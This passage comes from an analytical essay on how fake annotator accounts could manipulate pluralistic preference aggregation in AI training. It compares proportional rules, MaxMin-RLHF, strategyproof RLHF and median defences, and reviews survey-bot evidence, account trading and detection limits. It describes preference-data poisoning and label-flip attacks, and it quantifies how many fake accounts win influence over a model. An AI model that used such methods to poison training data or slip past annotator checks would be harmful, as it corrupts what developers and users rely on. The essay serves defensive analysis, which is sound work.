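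Other results are less alarming. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), corrupting 10% of the pairs produced the attacker's behaviour in 30% of tests on one model and 7% on another. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the corrupted pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to what they wrote. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds data may need a large amount to mislead this kind of training. It also cites newer work in which flipping a small, selected set of labels was enough.

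These experiments corrupted the data directly, but a fake annotator usually labels whichever pairs the developer assigns, and cannot write new pairs or search the whole dataset for the most useful labels to flip. The smallest shares of corrupted data therefore probably understate how many accounts an attacker would need. They still show that a group far below any quota might change a model's behaviour on a subject where honest annotators have provided few labels.

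### Making behaviour proportional to support

Kim and colleagues try to remove the sudden switch at 50% by making the model's behaviour follow the size of each group. They group annotators by first choice. Let wₖ be the share of annotators whose first choice is response yₖ, and π(yₖ) the probability that the trained model gives that response. They propose two axioms.

- Population-proportional alignment: π(yₖ)/wₖ ≥ α for every response. The strength α is above 0 and at most 1, and it may depend on the ballots. With α = 1, every group gets exactly its share.
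- Population-bounded manipulability: if the supporters of yₖ misreport their rankings in any way, π(yₖ) is still at most γ₁wₖ + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group that makes up the whole population can then be certain of getting its response every time.

Random dictatorship, which adopts the first choice on one randomly drawn ballot, is a useful benchmark. It satisfies both axioms in their strongest form, with α = 1, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0. If no honest annotator supports a response, fake annotators who make up a share s of the total get it chosen with probability exactly s. If a share q of honest annotators supports it, the fake annotators raise its probability from q to (1 − s)q + s.

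Comparison data isn't enough to apply this rule, because different first choices can lead to the same comparisons. Suppose half the annotators rank A over B over C, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison is a tie, and A and C each get half of the first choices. If half instead rank B over A over C and the other half rank them in reverse, every comparison is still a tie, but B and C each get half of the first choices.

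Kim and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit for each group. For each response yᵢ, they find the rival that beats it most often and take the share of annotators who prefer yᵢ to that rival. Call this share uᵢ. Everyone whose first choice is yᵢ belongs to it, so wᵢ can't exceed uᵢ. The model then gives each response in proportion to its limit:

π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M), where M is the number of responses.

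With two responses, uᵢ equals wᵢ and the method matches random dictatorship. With more than two, the limits can add up to more than 1, and each group is then guaranteed only its share divided by that sum. A developer can calculate the sum from the data.

The supporters of yₖ already rank it first, so lying cannot raise uₖ and can only lower the limits of other responses. Kim and colleagues prove that π(yₖ) is therefore at most uₖ/(uₖ + 1 − wₖ), which is never above (1 + wₖ)/2. For a group with a tenth of the annotators, (1 + wₖ)/2 is 55%, a weak guarantee. The bound that uses uₖ is tighter when few other annotators like the group's response. If uₖ is also a tenth, that bound is 10%.

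### What the manipulation bound means for sybils

The second axiom compares honest and dishonest reports from the same people, and keeps the size of every group fixed. Sybils change those sizes. If an attacker adds 100 fake accounts that favor x to 900 honest annotators who don't, a tenth of the reported population favors x, and the axiom sets the same limit as it would for a real group of that size. The limit rises as the attacker opens more accounts.

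The method's formula does limit fake accounts, even though the axiom does not. Let U be the sum of all the limits before the attack. A fake share s can raise the limit of x from uₓ to at most (1 − s)uₓ + s, and it cannot push any rival's limit uⱼ below (1 − s)uⱼ. The new probability of x is therefore at most

((1 − s)uₓ + s) / ((1 − s)U + s).

Since every uᵢ is at least wᵢ and the shares wᵢ add up to 1, U is at least 1. The new probability is therefore at most (1 − s)π(x) + s, where π(x) is the old probability. This bound is the formula for random dictatorship, so 100 fakes among 1,000 ballots can raise the probability of a response by at most ten percentage points, however close the honest vote is. The calculation assumes that the developer gives all accounts equal weight and has enough comparisons to estimate every preference accurately.

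However, proportionality also helps an attacker whose response everyone else rejects. In a choice between two responses, 21 fake annotators against 900 unanimous annotators achieve nothing under a pooled reward model, but under random dictatorship the model would give their response 2.3% of the time. That rate may be harmless for a question of style, but it would be far too high for dangerous medical advice.

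Even with honest annotators, proportional sampling gives users some answers they dislike. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the choice a developer faces when users are split nearly evenly. The developer can leave 49% of users unhappy all the time, or sample answers in proportion and leave everyone unhappy about half the time. The paper proposes adapting the reward model to each user instead.

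Kim and colleagues let a developer choose a point between the two by multiplying each uᵢ by exp(βuᵢ) before dividing by the total. (This β is separate from the drift penalty.) Setting β = 0 gives the method above. As β grows, all the probability shifts to the response with the highest limit, and a small bloc can again decide a close contest.

One experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. It measured how often people would prefer each method's film to one picked at random, and α, the fraction of its proportional share that the worst-served group received. People would prefer RLHF's film 78% of the time and NLHF's 77%, but α was 0 for both. For the new method with β = 0, the figure was 60%, with an α of 0.49. When one group misreported, the probability of its favourite film rose on average by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under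 NLHF and less than 0.1 under the new method with β = 1.

The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten questions about favourite colours, using 10,000 comparisons based on 1,000 simulated annotators. With β = 0, α was only 0.09, compared with 0 for the standard method, direct preference optimization. On a more realistic set of 52,000 prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, the new method raised α from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups that wanted different levels of expertise, and from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that wanted different styles. The manipulation tests changed what existing groups reported but did not add accounts.

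Random dictatorship may be easier to use in training than it sounds. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model by its average effect on people across the choices it will face. It assumes that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same known features. Under that assumption, a single model can match, exactly or as closely as desired, the expected effect of drawing an annotator at random and training a model for that person alone. An attacker with 10% of the accounts would then have a certain but partial influence on the single model, instead of a one-in-ten chance of complete control.

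### Separate reward models for inferred groups

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, infers groups from the comparisons in a loop. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the language model to maximise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off:

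maximise over π: min over groups u of F_u(π),

where F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to policy π, less the usual drift penalty. At each step the algorithm finds the least satisfied group and updates the language model in its favour.

The max-min objective does not take group size into account. *MPO* (2025) shows that it results from taking the more common objective, a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, and choosing the least favourable weights. A group's weight therefore depends on how dissatisfied it is, and whoever invents a group can choose how dissatisfied it appears.

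Suppose 900 honest annotators prefer response A, 30 fake annotators always prefer B, and the algorithm puts them in separate groups. If a group's satisfaction is the probability that the model gives its preferred response, the worse-off group does best when the model gives B half the time, even though the fakes are 3.2% of the accounts.

The table compares the designs on a choice between A and B. There are 900 honest annotators, and the attacker adds 100 fakes who want B. The table shows the probability of B before and after the attack, assuming that there is no drift penalty and that MaxMin-RLHF separates the groups perfectly.

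| Honest support for B | Pooled reward model | Random dictatorship, or Kim and colleagues' method with β = 0 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 50% |
| 10% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 19% | 50% → 50% |
| 45% | 0% → 100% | 45% → 50.5% | 50% → 50% |

MaxMin-RLHF is the easiest of these to exploit when no real annotator wants B. Once a real group wants B, adding fake annotators to it has no effect, because the group already has its full influence. The attacker can gain more by inventing several groups with different demands. If one fake group wants B and another wants C, the honest majority's response drops to a third. The Adams method of allocating seats had a similar weakness.

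An attacker first has to get the invented group its own reward model. The developer normally fixes the number of groups, and if there are only two, the algorithm may put 30 fakes into a large honest group, where they change little. The fakes are more likely to get their own group if they answer consistently and differently from everyone else, but the minimum number needed is unknown. Each reward model's comparisons determine only the differences between its scores, so which group counts as worst off can depend on how the developer puts the scores of separate models on a common scale.

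The experiments show the intended benefit for real minorities. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 training users, split evenly between two groups, and the algorithm had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. In one comparison, a model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mixture of the groups, the figures were 55% for the larger group and 45% for the smaller. The MaxMin model learned from groups of equal size, so the comparison does not show how well the method detects a very small group.

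Sorting raters into groups can also be much less accurate. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Their clusters matched the real groups with a score of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Training a separate reward model for each cluster still raised overall accuracy from 47% to 68%. Their method is meant to give small groups about as much attention as large ones, which would also favour a small fake group.

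A developer can't reliably remove fabricated groups by discarding clusters whose members look like copies of one another. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which is about AI agents that report evidence, proves that it is not always possible to tell from reports alone whether agreement is independent, because separate observations can produce identical reports and a single observation can be reworked into very different ones. The same problem arises with preferences, as it did with the deaf association's matching ballots.

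### Training methods that discourage lying

The manipulations described so far work because annotators can influence the model by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether training can remove the incentive to misreport. They assume that each annotator scores responses by a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer wants to maximise average satisfaction.

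One of their examples has two features, which could be detail and friendliness. Response a scores 1/2 on both, and response b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on friendliness. Annotator 1 cares only about detail, so a is worth 1/2 and b is worth 3/4. Annotator 2 cares only about friendliness, so a is worth 1/2 and b is worth 0. The totals are 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so training on honest reports produces a.

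Annotator 1 then pretends to dislike friendliness as strongly as they like detail. Their reported value for a drops to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which reduces a's total to 1/2, while b's stays at 3/4. The model now gives b, and annotator 1 is better off. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof either.

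A method that fully protects against strategic voting (a strategyproof method) can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of annotators, not seats. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. In the first case everyone else may want the opposite, and in the second both options may be worthless to everybody. With 900 annotators, the worst-case guarantee would be about 0.1% of the best possible average, though ordinary cases could turn out much better.

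Their alternative accepts a small incentive to lie. It has four steps.

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights separately from that annotator's own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, allowing for every value within the margins.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

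An annotator's possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons they label. The method also approaches the best average satisfaction as both the number of annotators and the comparisons per annotator grow, but with more annotators, each one has to label many more comparisons. The proofs assume that policies can adjust every feature independently, which may not be true of real language models.

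The guarantee covers one annotator at a time, so a person with many accounts can still move the median, as in the earlier example of bluntness ratings. Suppose 100 fake accounts join 900 honest annotators and report an extremely high weight for one feature. The median of the 1,000 reports is then about the 500th lowest honest report, which is at the 56th percentile of honest reports instead of the 50th. For a fake share s below one half, this percentile is 1/(2(1 − s)), which reaches 75% when a third of the accounts are fake. If more than half are fake, the attacker can set the weight freely.

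A shift to the 56th percentile has little effect if honest annotators mostly agree. But suppose 468 of them want a low weight, 432 want a high one, and nobody wants anything in between. The median is low, and 37 fakes asking for a high weight are enough to make it high. The median is therefore no safer than a majority vote on a polarised feature.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) measures the effect of fake participants in another field. Hospitals train a shared medical model by combining their updates, and fake hospitals send noise. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.83 under plain averaging when 17% of participants were fake, and 0.57 when 33% were. A defence that compared the size of each update with the median failed when 60% were fake, because the median was then itself a fake update, and the model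 scored 0.44. These attackers wanted to ruin the model, which is a cruder aim than steering it.

### Limiting what each account can change

A median doesn't protect a response that no honest annotator has scored, because a single fake score then becomes the median. This can happen when a platform has thousands of responses and most people score only a few. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by requiring that removing any one voter change no option's score by more than a fixed amount L, so F malicious voters can shift a score by at most F × L.

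One of their building blocks is a median with a pull towards zero. It picks the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|,

where θₙ is the score from voter n, and the sum covers only those who scored the option. Suppose L is 0.1 and zero is a neutral score. If one fake annotator gives an otherwise unscored response an enormous score, the result is 0.1. Ten fakes raise it to 1. If four honest annotators also score the response, all below zero, they cancel four of the fakes and the result is 0.6.

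A lower L reduces the influence of each honest voter as well as each fake account. Allouah and colleagues construct a second rule that respects the same limit and returns the ordinary average once enough people have scored an option. For scores between −1 and 1, this takes 80 voters when L is 0.1 and 800 when L is 0.01. With fewer voters, the result may differ from their average score.

The limit also applies per account, so an attacker who wants ten times the effect can open ten times as many accounts. Allouah and colleagues give every voter one unit of voting rights in their main analysis, but also cover voters with different amounts. If a developer could divide a single unit among one person's accounts, extra accounts would be as useless as they are on Polkadot. The rule takes voting rights as an input, so the developer would need another way to find out which accounts belong to the same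 person.

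## How fake annotators enter, and what their ballots reveal

Extra accounts help an attacker only if they get past whoever controls admission. When a developer hires annotators, it or its contractor decides whom to recruit and pay. With a paid online panel, a company that sells access to its pool of survey-takers makes that decision. In open consultations, and in products that ask users to rate answers, anyone who can open an account can usually take part.

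Nobody has documented an attack on a proportional rule in AI training, but there has been little to attack because no such rule is known to have been used. An and Du still list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems. The known cases of fake annotators involve people who cheat for money. These cases show how easily accounts change hands and how well machine-written answers pass as human, but the people involved had no stake in which answers won.

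### Hired annotators

Hired annotators usually have to prove who they are before they start work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts that gets around this check at Outlier, an annotation platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays by local rates, so a worker in Kenya can earn much more through an account registered in Spain or Canada. Some workers buy such accounts, while others work on someone else's account and split the pay.

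A seller offered an account for $70 to a reporter posing as a buyer. The reporter paid $100 in two instalments, but the seller then asked for another $50 and never handed over the account. Someone else offered an Indian account for $25. At $70 each, the 100 accounts in the opening case would cost $7,000, but the real price may be far from this because the $70 quote came from a seller who never delivered.

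One man said that he managed a team of workers in Kenya and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If such a manager told the team how to answer, 40 accounts could win one of ten places against up to 360 honest annotators. A search for duplicates might find nothing, because each account could have a different worker and registered owner. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts, and the blocks he described suggest that it catches some of them.

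Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an *Inc.* report on a Scale AI project that trained Google's systems between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text written by a chatbot. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers at once. Scale AI disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything.

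Reviewers can recognise gibberish or a wrong sum. But when two responses are equally good, either choice is acceptable, so a reviewer can find no mistake in any single label from a bloc that always prefers the response naming a certain company. Only someone who compared many labels from many accounts would see the pattern.

### Paid online panels

The best evidence comes from survey panels, because survey researchers test the quality of their own data and publish the results. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys. It first draws a persona with an age, education, state and party, using probabilities based on the US census. A language model then answers each question to fit the persona and the answers already given. Another part of the program enters the answers at a human pace.

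Westwood had a program answer 20 standard attention checks as each of 300 personas, and it made ten errors in 6,000 trials. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code.

Westwood turned the personas into a bloc by adding one instruction, to favour the Republican Party. The share choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. Their reported party affiliations hardly changed, so checking the sample's political make-up would not have revealed the instruction.

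Answering a survey cost about $0.05, and a typical survey pays $1.50. At those rates, an attacker would spend about $5 to fill in a hundred ballots and earn $150. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those polls averaged 1,599 respondents. With 1,599 honest annotators, an attacker would need 178 fake ones to claim one of ten seats. Changing the leader in the polls would have taken fewer because the candidates were nearly tied.

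These figures do not include the cost of the accounts. Westwood generated most of the answers without entering them through a survey website, and he did not test whether the program could join a panel and stay on it. He does not claim that such programs dominate panels.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood treats three different things as one: a person who gets help from a chatbot, a program that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and a program that maintains a panel account by itself. They argue that he demonstrated only the second, and that a program in a real panel would also need a credible account history. One of them works for Prolific, a panel company, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply.

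The distinction matters for estimating how much survey data is already bad. It is less reassuring about a deliberate attack, because someone who wants 100 ballots in one vote does not need a fully autonomous program. They could obtain the accounts by hand and use the program only to fill in the answers.

Estimates of how many fake respondents panels contain differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a pre-registered study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, estimates that 11–16% of respondents were automated on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace for small online tasks, and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of old scripted bots than those of language models.

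Prolific funded the study and built its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that in a test the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. With only 124 people in the test, the detector could still mistake up to about 2.4% of people for AI, at 95% confidence. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the detector because Prolific has not given them access to it. The study recruited participants with high approval ratings, which may have kept out some dishonest accounts.

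*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to separate people from AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. These figures may be higher partly because the tests detect different things. A person who consults a chatbot could fail a test for machine-like answers while using an ordinary browser.

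That kind of help is common. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes signs of language model use in up to 45% of submissions to the researchers' own studies. That figure is meant to illustrate the problem, not to estimate its extent.

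Someone who pastes in a chatbot's text may still be one real person entitled to one ballot. Bots that answer at random do more damage to a proportional rule, even if nobody directs them, because they reduce real groups' share of the ballots. If 160 of 1,000 ballots came from bots, which is roughly the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, the quota would rise from 84 to 100.

### Open participation and product feedback

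Open consultations have the weakest control over admission. There seems to be no published count of fake accounts in consultations about AI or in product feedback, but the market for social media accounts gives a rough idea of the supply. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts on sale across 11 marketplaces. Anyone willing to buy one could enter a consultation that requires only an existing social media account.

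A developer that collects feedback from its own product has more information about its annotators than the organiser of a consultation does, because it can see how each account has used the product over time. It could also count feedback only from paying customers, which would make each fake account a recurring expense but exclude users of the free version.

In *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) assume that an organiser can limit false names but not eliminate them. In their model of a vote between two options, each voter independently draws a number of identities from a probability distribution. The organiser then tests whether the result is likely to be correct.

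Suppose option A gets 520 votes and option B gets 480. If 90% of voters have one account and 10% have ten, the average is 1.9 accounts per voter, so about 526 people cast the 1,000 votes. Even if those people were split equally between A and B, chance differences in how many ten-account voters each side had would typically produce a gap of about 62 votes. A 40-vote lead is therefore poor evidence that more people prefer A.

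This kind of test works when the number of accounts a person has is unrelated to how that person votes. A deliberate attacker breaks that assumption by opening accounts for one side only.

### What ballots alone cannot reveal

Suppose a developer finds a group of 100 annotators with nearly identical ballots and wants to know whether it is real. Let B stand for the ballots, and write P(B | fake) and P(B | real) for the probabilities that a fake group and a real group would produce them. By Bayes' rule,

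odds of fake after seeing B = odds of fake before × P(B | fake) / P(B | real).

If the attacker copies the way a real group votes, the ballots are equally probable whether the group is fake or real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the ballots don't change the odds that the group is fake. If the developer believed beforehand that 1 in 20 tight groups was fake, that is still the right estimate, no matter how sophisticated the analysis of the ballots is.

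A test that uses only ballots must also flag both kinds of group equally often in this case. If it catches 90% of the fake groups, it removes 90% of the real ones. When the imitation is imperfect, a test can do better, but only up to a limit. Statisticians measure the difference between two sources of data by their total variation distance, d, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. For every possible test,

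catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ d.

With d = 0.05, a test that wrongly flags 2% of real groups can catch at most 7% of fake ones.

Attackers need to know how real groups vote in order to imitate them. Outside auditors need the ballots to check that a slate satisfies EJR+, but if a developer publishes them for this purpose, attackers can also use them to write more convincing fake ballots.

However, camouflage can increase the number of accounts an attacker needs under proportional rules. In the opening case, each fake annotator approves only one principle, which looks suspicious if honest annotators typically approve several. Suppose the fakes also approve some popular principles, each with 500 honest approvers. Under the Method of Equal Shares, they must help pay for those principles. If the rule buys the popular principles first and divides their cost equally among all approvers, the number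 of accounts needed to win the seat rises from 100 to 123 with one popular principle added, and to 209 with three.

The fakes could avoid this cost by adding principles that are certain to lose. This lengthens their ballots without spending any money, but it also makes them look less like honest ballots. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a cheap seat and a perfect imitation, unless a real group with the same unusual tastes already exists.

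### Signals from outside the ballots

Information beyond the ballots can separate two groups whose ballots match. CloudResearch, a panel company, says it monitors device characteristics, mouse movements, typing patterns and the time spent on each question. Panels can also compare an account's behaviour across months of surveys. Most claims about how well these checks work come from companies that sell them.

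Response times are easy to misread. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026 that unusual response times in one of their datasets might point to bots on Prolific. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers were insufficient but maintained that online studies are at risk. An attacker can also slow a program down, as Westwood did by matching reading times to each persona's education.

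Shared devices and locations can reveal that one party controls several accounts. In the keystroke study, participants whose answers were probably not their own were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant. But people in one household or office also share locations, and an attacker can spread accounts across locations or hire people who live in different places. WU Vienna university's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* warns that checks based on internet addresses must also comply with EU data-protection rules.

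Payment records help detect fake annotators when many accounts pay out to one person. They help less with rented accounts, where the registered owner receives the money and shares it privately. Unpaid consultations have no payments to trace.

Copied or meaningless free-text answers used to expose fake annotators. Westwood's program gave varied answers to the same question, with an average similarity of about 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical, and made more spelling mistakes when using less educated personas. Keystroke records can still show that someone pasted an answer, but they don't catch a program that types.

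Consistency over time is a poor test of whether a ballot is sincere, although it makes an attack harder when the attacker has to keep up a false history for months. A program with a fixed instruction can answer the same way every time, while real people often don't. Suppose a developer repeats some questions to 900 honest annotators and 100 fakes, then drops the 500 least consistent, who all turn out to be honest. The fakes now make up a fifth of the remaining 500 ballots, which guarantees them two seats of ten if they all approve the same two principles.

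Detection is easier to judge by how many more accounts it forces an attacker to open than by whether it stops the attack. Suppose a test wrongly removes 2.4% of the 900 honest annotators, leaving about 878, and catches 90% of the fakes. The attacker needs 98 surviving accounts to claim a seat, so it must open about 980. If it learns to avoid the test and the catch rate drops to 50%, 196 are enough. Combining independent signals should keep the catch rate higher, but developers can measure that rate only against attacks they have thought of. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, calls the present threat "more hypothetical than empirical" but expects the capability to improve.

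### Discounting ballots that agree

A developer that cannot identify fakes could give less weight to ballots that resemble one another. This idea is best developed in quadratic funding, a method of dividing a subsidy among public projects so that many small donors count for more than one large donor. If donor i gives cᵢ to a project, the project receives (Σ√cᵢ)² in total. If four donors give $1 each, the project receives $16, of which $12 is subsidy. The subsidy is $2 for each of the six pairs of donors, so an attacker can increase it by splitting a gift among fake donors.

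Pairwise-bounded quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2019, reduces the subsidy for pairs that support many of the same projects. Applied to approval ballots, the same discount would give option x the support

D(x) = Σ M / (M + |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ|),

where the sum covers every pair of annotators who approve x, and |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| is the number of options that both members of the pair approve. The constant M sets how mild the discount is. The table shows the result with M = 3 for four annotators, who form six pairs.

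| Four annotators who all approve x | Options each pair shares | Weight per pair | D(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes who approve only x | 1 | 3/4 | 4.5 |
| Fakes who approve x and two other options | 3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Association members who approve x and eight popular options | 9 | 1/4 | 1.5 |

The discount restrains a bloc that wants several seats, because its members have to approve several of the same options, but it does little against fake annotators who want only one seat. Members of the deaf association who approve the captions principle along with eight popular ones lose far more to the discount than these fakes do, because they also agree with one another about ordinary things.

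A developer could measure overlap as a fraction of each ballot instead, which would make single-option fakes look as similar as possible. The attacker could then add a different set of losing options to each ballot.

Cluster-based variants of quadratic funding sort donors into groups, for example by their memberships or past behaviour. Each group then adds the square root of its members' total gifts to the sum that is squared. If everyone gives $1, a group of 100 adds 10 to that sum, while 100 unconnected donors add 100.

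Suppose a proportional rule discounted ballots in this way, so that a group of g counted as √g ballots. Against 900 unconnected annotators, the association's 100 members would count as ten ballots out of 910, far below the quota of 91 for one of ten seats. To win a seat, the association would need √g ≥ (900 + √g)/10, which means 10,000 members instead of 100. An attacker would still need only 100 fakes if they appeared unconnected.

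Large groups lose even more. If 500 annotators belong to one group and another 500 are unconnected, the group counts as about 22 ballots out of 522. PJR would have guaranteed the group five of ten seats if its members shared five options, but after the discount it guarantees them none.

Discounting like-minded ballots enough to push a full quota of them below the threshold gives up the JR guarantee, which counts every ballot equally. The most extreme discount counts each distinct ballot only once. Milder discounts keep part of the guarantee, but they take the most weight from the groups that JR, PJR and EJR are meant to protect, because those groups are defined by their members' agreement.

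A discount is easier to defend when it depends on evidence of common control, such as 20 accounts sharing a device and a payment address, because it then affects few real groups. A discount based only on agreement penalises accounts for having a view in common, such as wanting captions.

### When people organise openly

Parties, unions and associations exist partly to make their members vote alike. Their cohesion is not fabricated if the members vote sincerely, but the fact that they are organised might still be a reason to give their ballots less weight.

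One reason to count such a bloc fully is that each member is a separate person who will live with the model's behaviour, and talking to the others doesn't take away their claim to be counted. Few annotators have time to read a list of 200 principles closely. A recommendation from a group they trust helps them vote in line with their interests, much as party labels do in an election. Majorities often don't need this help, because a principle that suits most people will collect approvals anyway. A penalty for organising would therefore fall mainly on minorities whose members would otherwise scatter their approvals and miss the quota.

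Critics of giving coordinated ballots full weight can point out that organisers do more than inform. A union can recruit its members as annotators until they are overrepresented relative to the public. Its leaders may also choose a line that most members would reject on reflection, in which case 100 ballots reflect the judgment of a small committee. And once one group organises, others have to do the same or lose seats, which could leave people without an organisation worse off.

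The first complaint is about who takes part, and selecting annotators at random addresses it more directly than a discount does. The second depends on how the members reached their ballots, since advice they can ignore is different from an instruction backed by pay or punishment. Secret ballots help prevent vote buying because the buyer cannot check how someone voted. Vote trading is harder to classify because legislators do it openly, but annotators who approve a principle they dislike in exchange for support elsewhere are still misreporting their preferences.

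Whether to discount ballots that agree depends on what the developer is asking. If annotators judge which of two answers is more accurate, their ballots are evidence about a fact, and agreement that comes from a common source adds little. By a standard statistical formula, 100 judgments with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair are only about as informative about the average as nine independent ones, so a discount makes sense even if everyone is honest. But if annotators say how they want a model to treat them, their ballots are claims to be represented. If a hundred deaf people want captions, each of them has a claim, however they came to agree. Proportional rules are designed for such claims, so openly organised, sincere blocs should count fully under them.

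Real tasks often mix questions of fact and questions of value. Whether a model should recommend a certain treatment depends on medical facts and on what patients value, and a developer would have to separate these questions before deciding how much a bloc's agreement should count.

### Agreement that nobody arranged

Annotators can also form an apparent group without meeting, being paid or wanting the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations do not record a settled preference. One person in a public dataset rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The median annotator in that dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

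Of 44 cases in which an annotator rated identical content inconsistently, 57% involved content that gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to have made up a judgment on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency between annotators, so a developer could not use these traits to screen out the people most likely to answer inconsistently.

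Such answers would mostly spread across the options if they were random. They become a problem for a proportional rule when the task's design pushes them toward the same option. Suppose 150 of 1,000 annotators have no opinion and approve whatever is first on the list. The first principle then has 150 matching ballots, above the quota of 100. If those annotators approve nothing else, JR guarantees the principle a seat, even if nobody particularly wants it. If the list has 50 principles, showing them to each annotator in a random order would spread those 150 approvals out to about three per principle.

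Wording is harder to randomise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, annotators gave them scores more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. They did not test approval ballots or look for cohesive groups, so it is an inference that inconsistent ratings could lead to an undeserved seat. A developer could check for this effect by giving different annotators different wordings of each principle and seeing whether the same group still appears.

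Chatbots could produce the same effect. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that people admit to using language models in nearly a third of cases in text-heavy crowd work, and warns that the model can systematically distort the results. When Westwood gave his personas no political instruction, 86.3% named China as America's main military rival. If 120 of 1,000 annotators independently asked the same chatbot to fill in their ballots, and 86.3% of those ballots approved the same principle, that principle would get about 104 approvals, enough for a seat, even though all 120 annotators are real people and nobody planned the outcome.

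## Verified identity as a defence

If a developer could ensure that every ballot came from a different person, the attacker in the opening case would have one ballot instead of 100, far below the quota. The developer would need to know only whether the person behind a ballot had already cast one, so a name or an address would matter only if it helped to establish that.

Showing that an annotator is human does not show that they have only one account. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs, do not stop a person from opening several accounts by hand. They also describe attempts to design a memory test that people could pass only once, because they would confuse the second attempt with the first. In trials with human subjects, these tests were far too unreliable to use. A cap on accounts per internet address has to be high, because many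 people may share an address. If the cap were ten, ten people at different addresses could still pose as 100 annotators.

### Documents, irises, credentials and contacts

A passport or identity card can show uniqueness if the state that issued it has checked that nobody holds two. Conitzer and Yokoo warned in 2010 that asking for something like a social security number would ruin most online applications, because people fear identity theft or want to stay anonymous. A newer approach is to read the chip in the document and pass on only an anonymised proof. But someone with two nationalities can hold two passports, and the anonymised proofs may not reveal that both belong to the same person.

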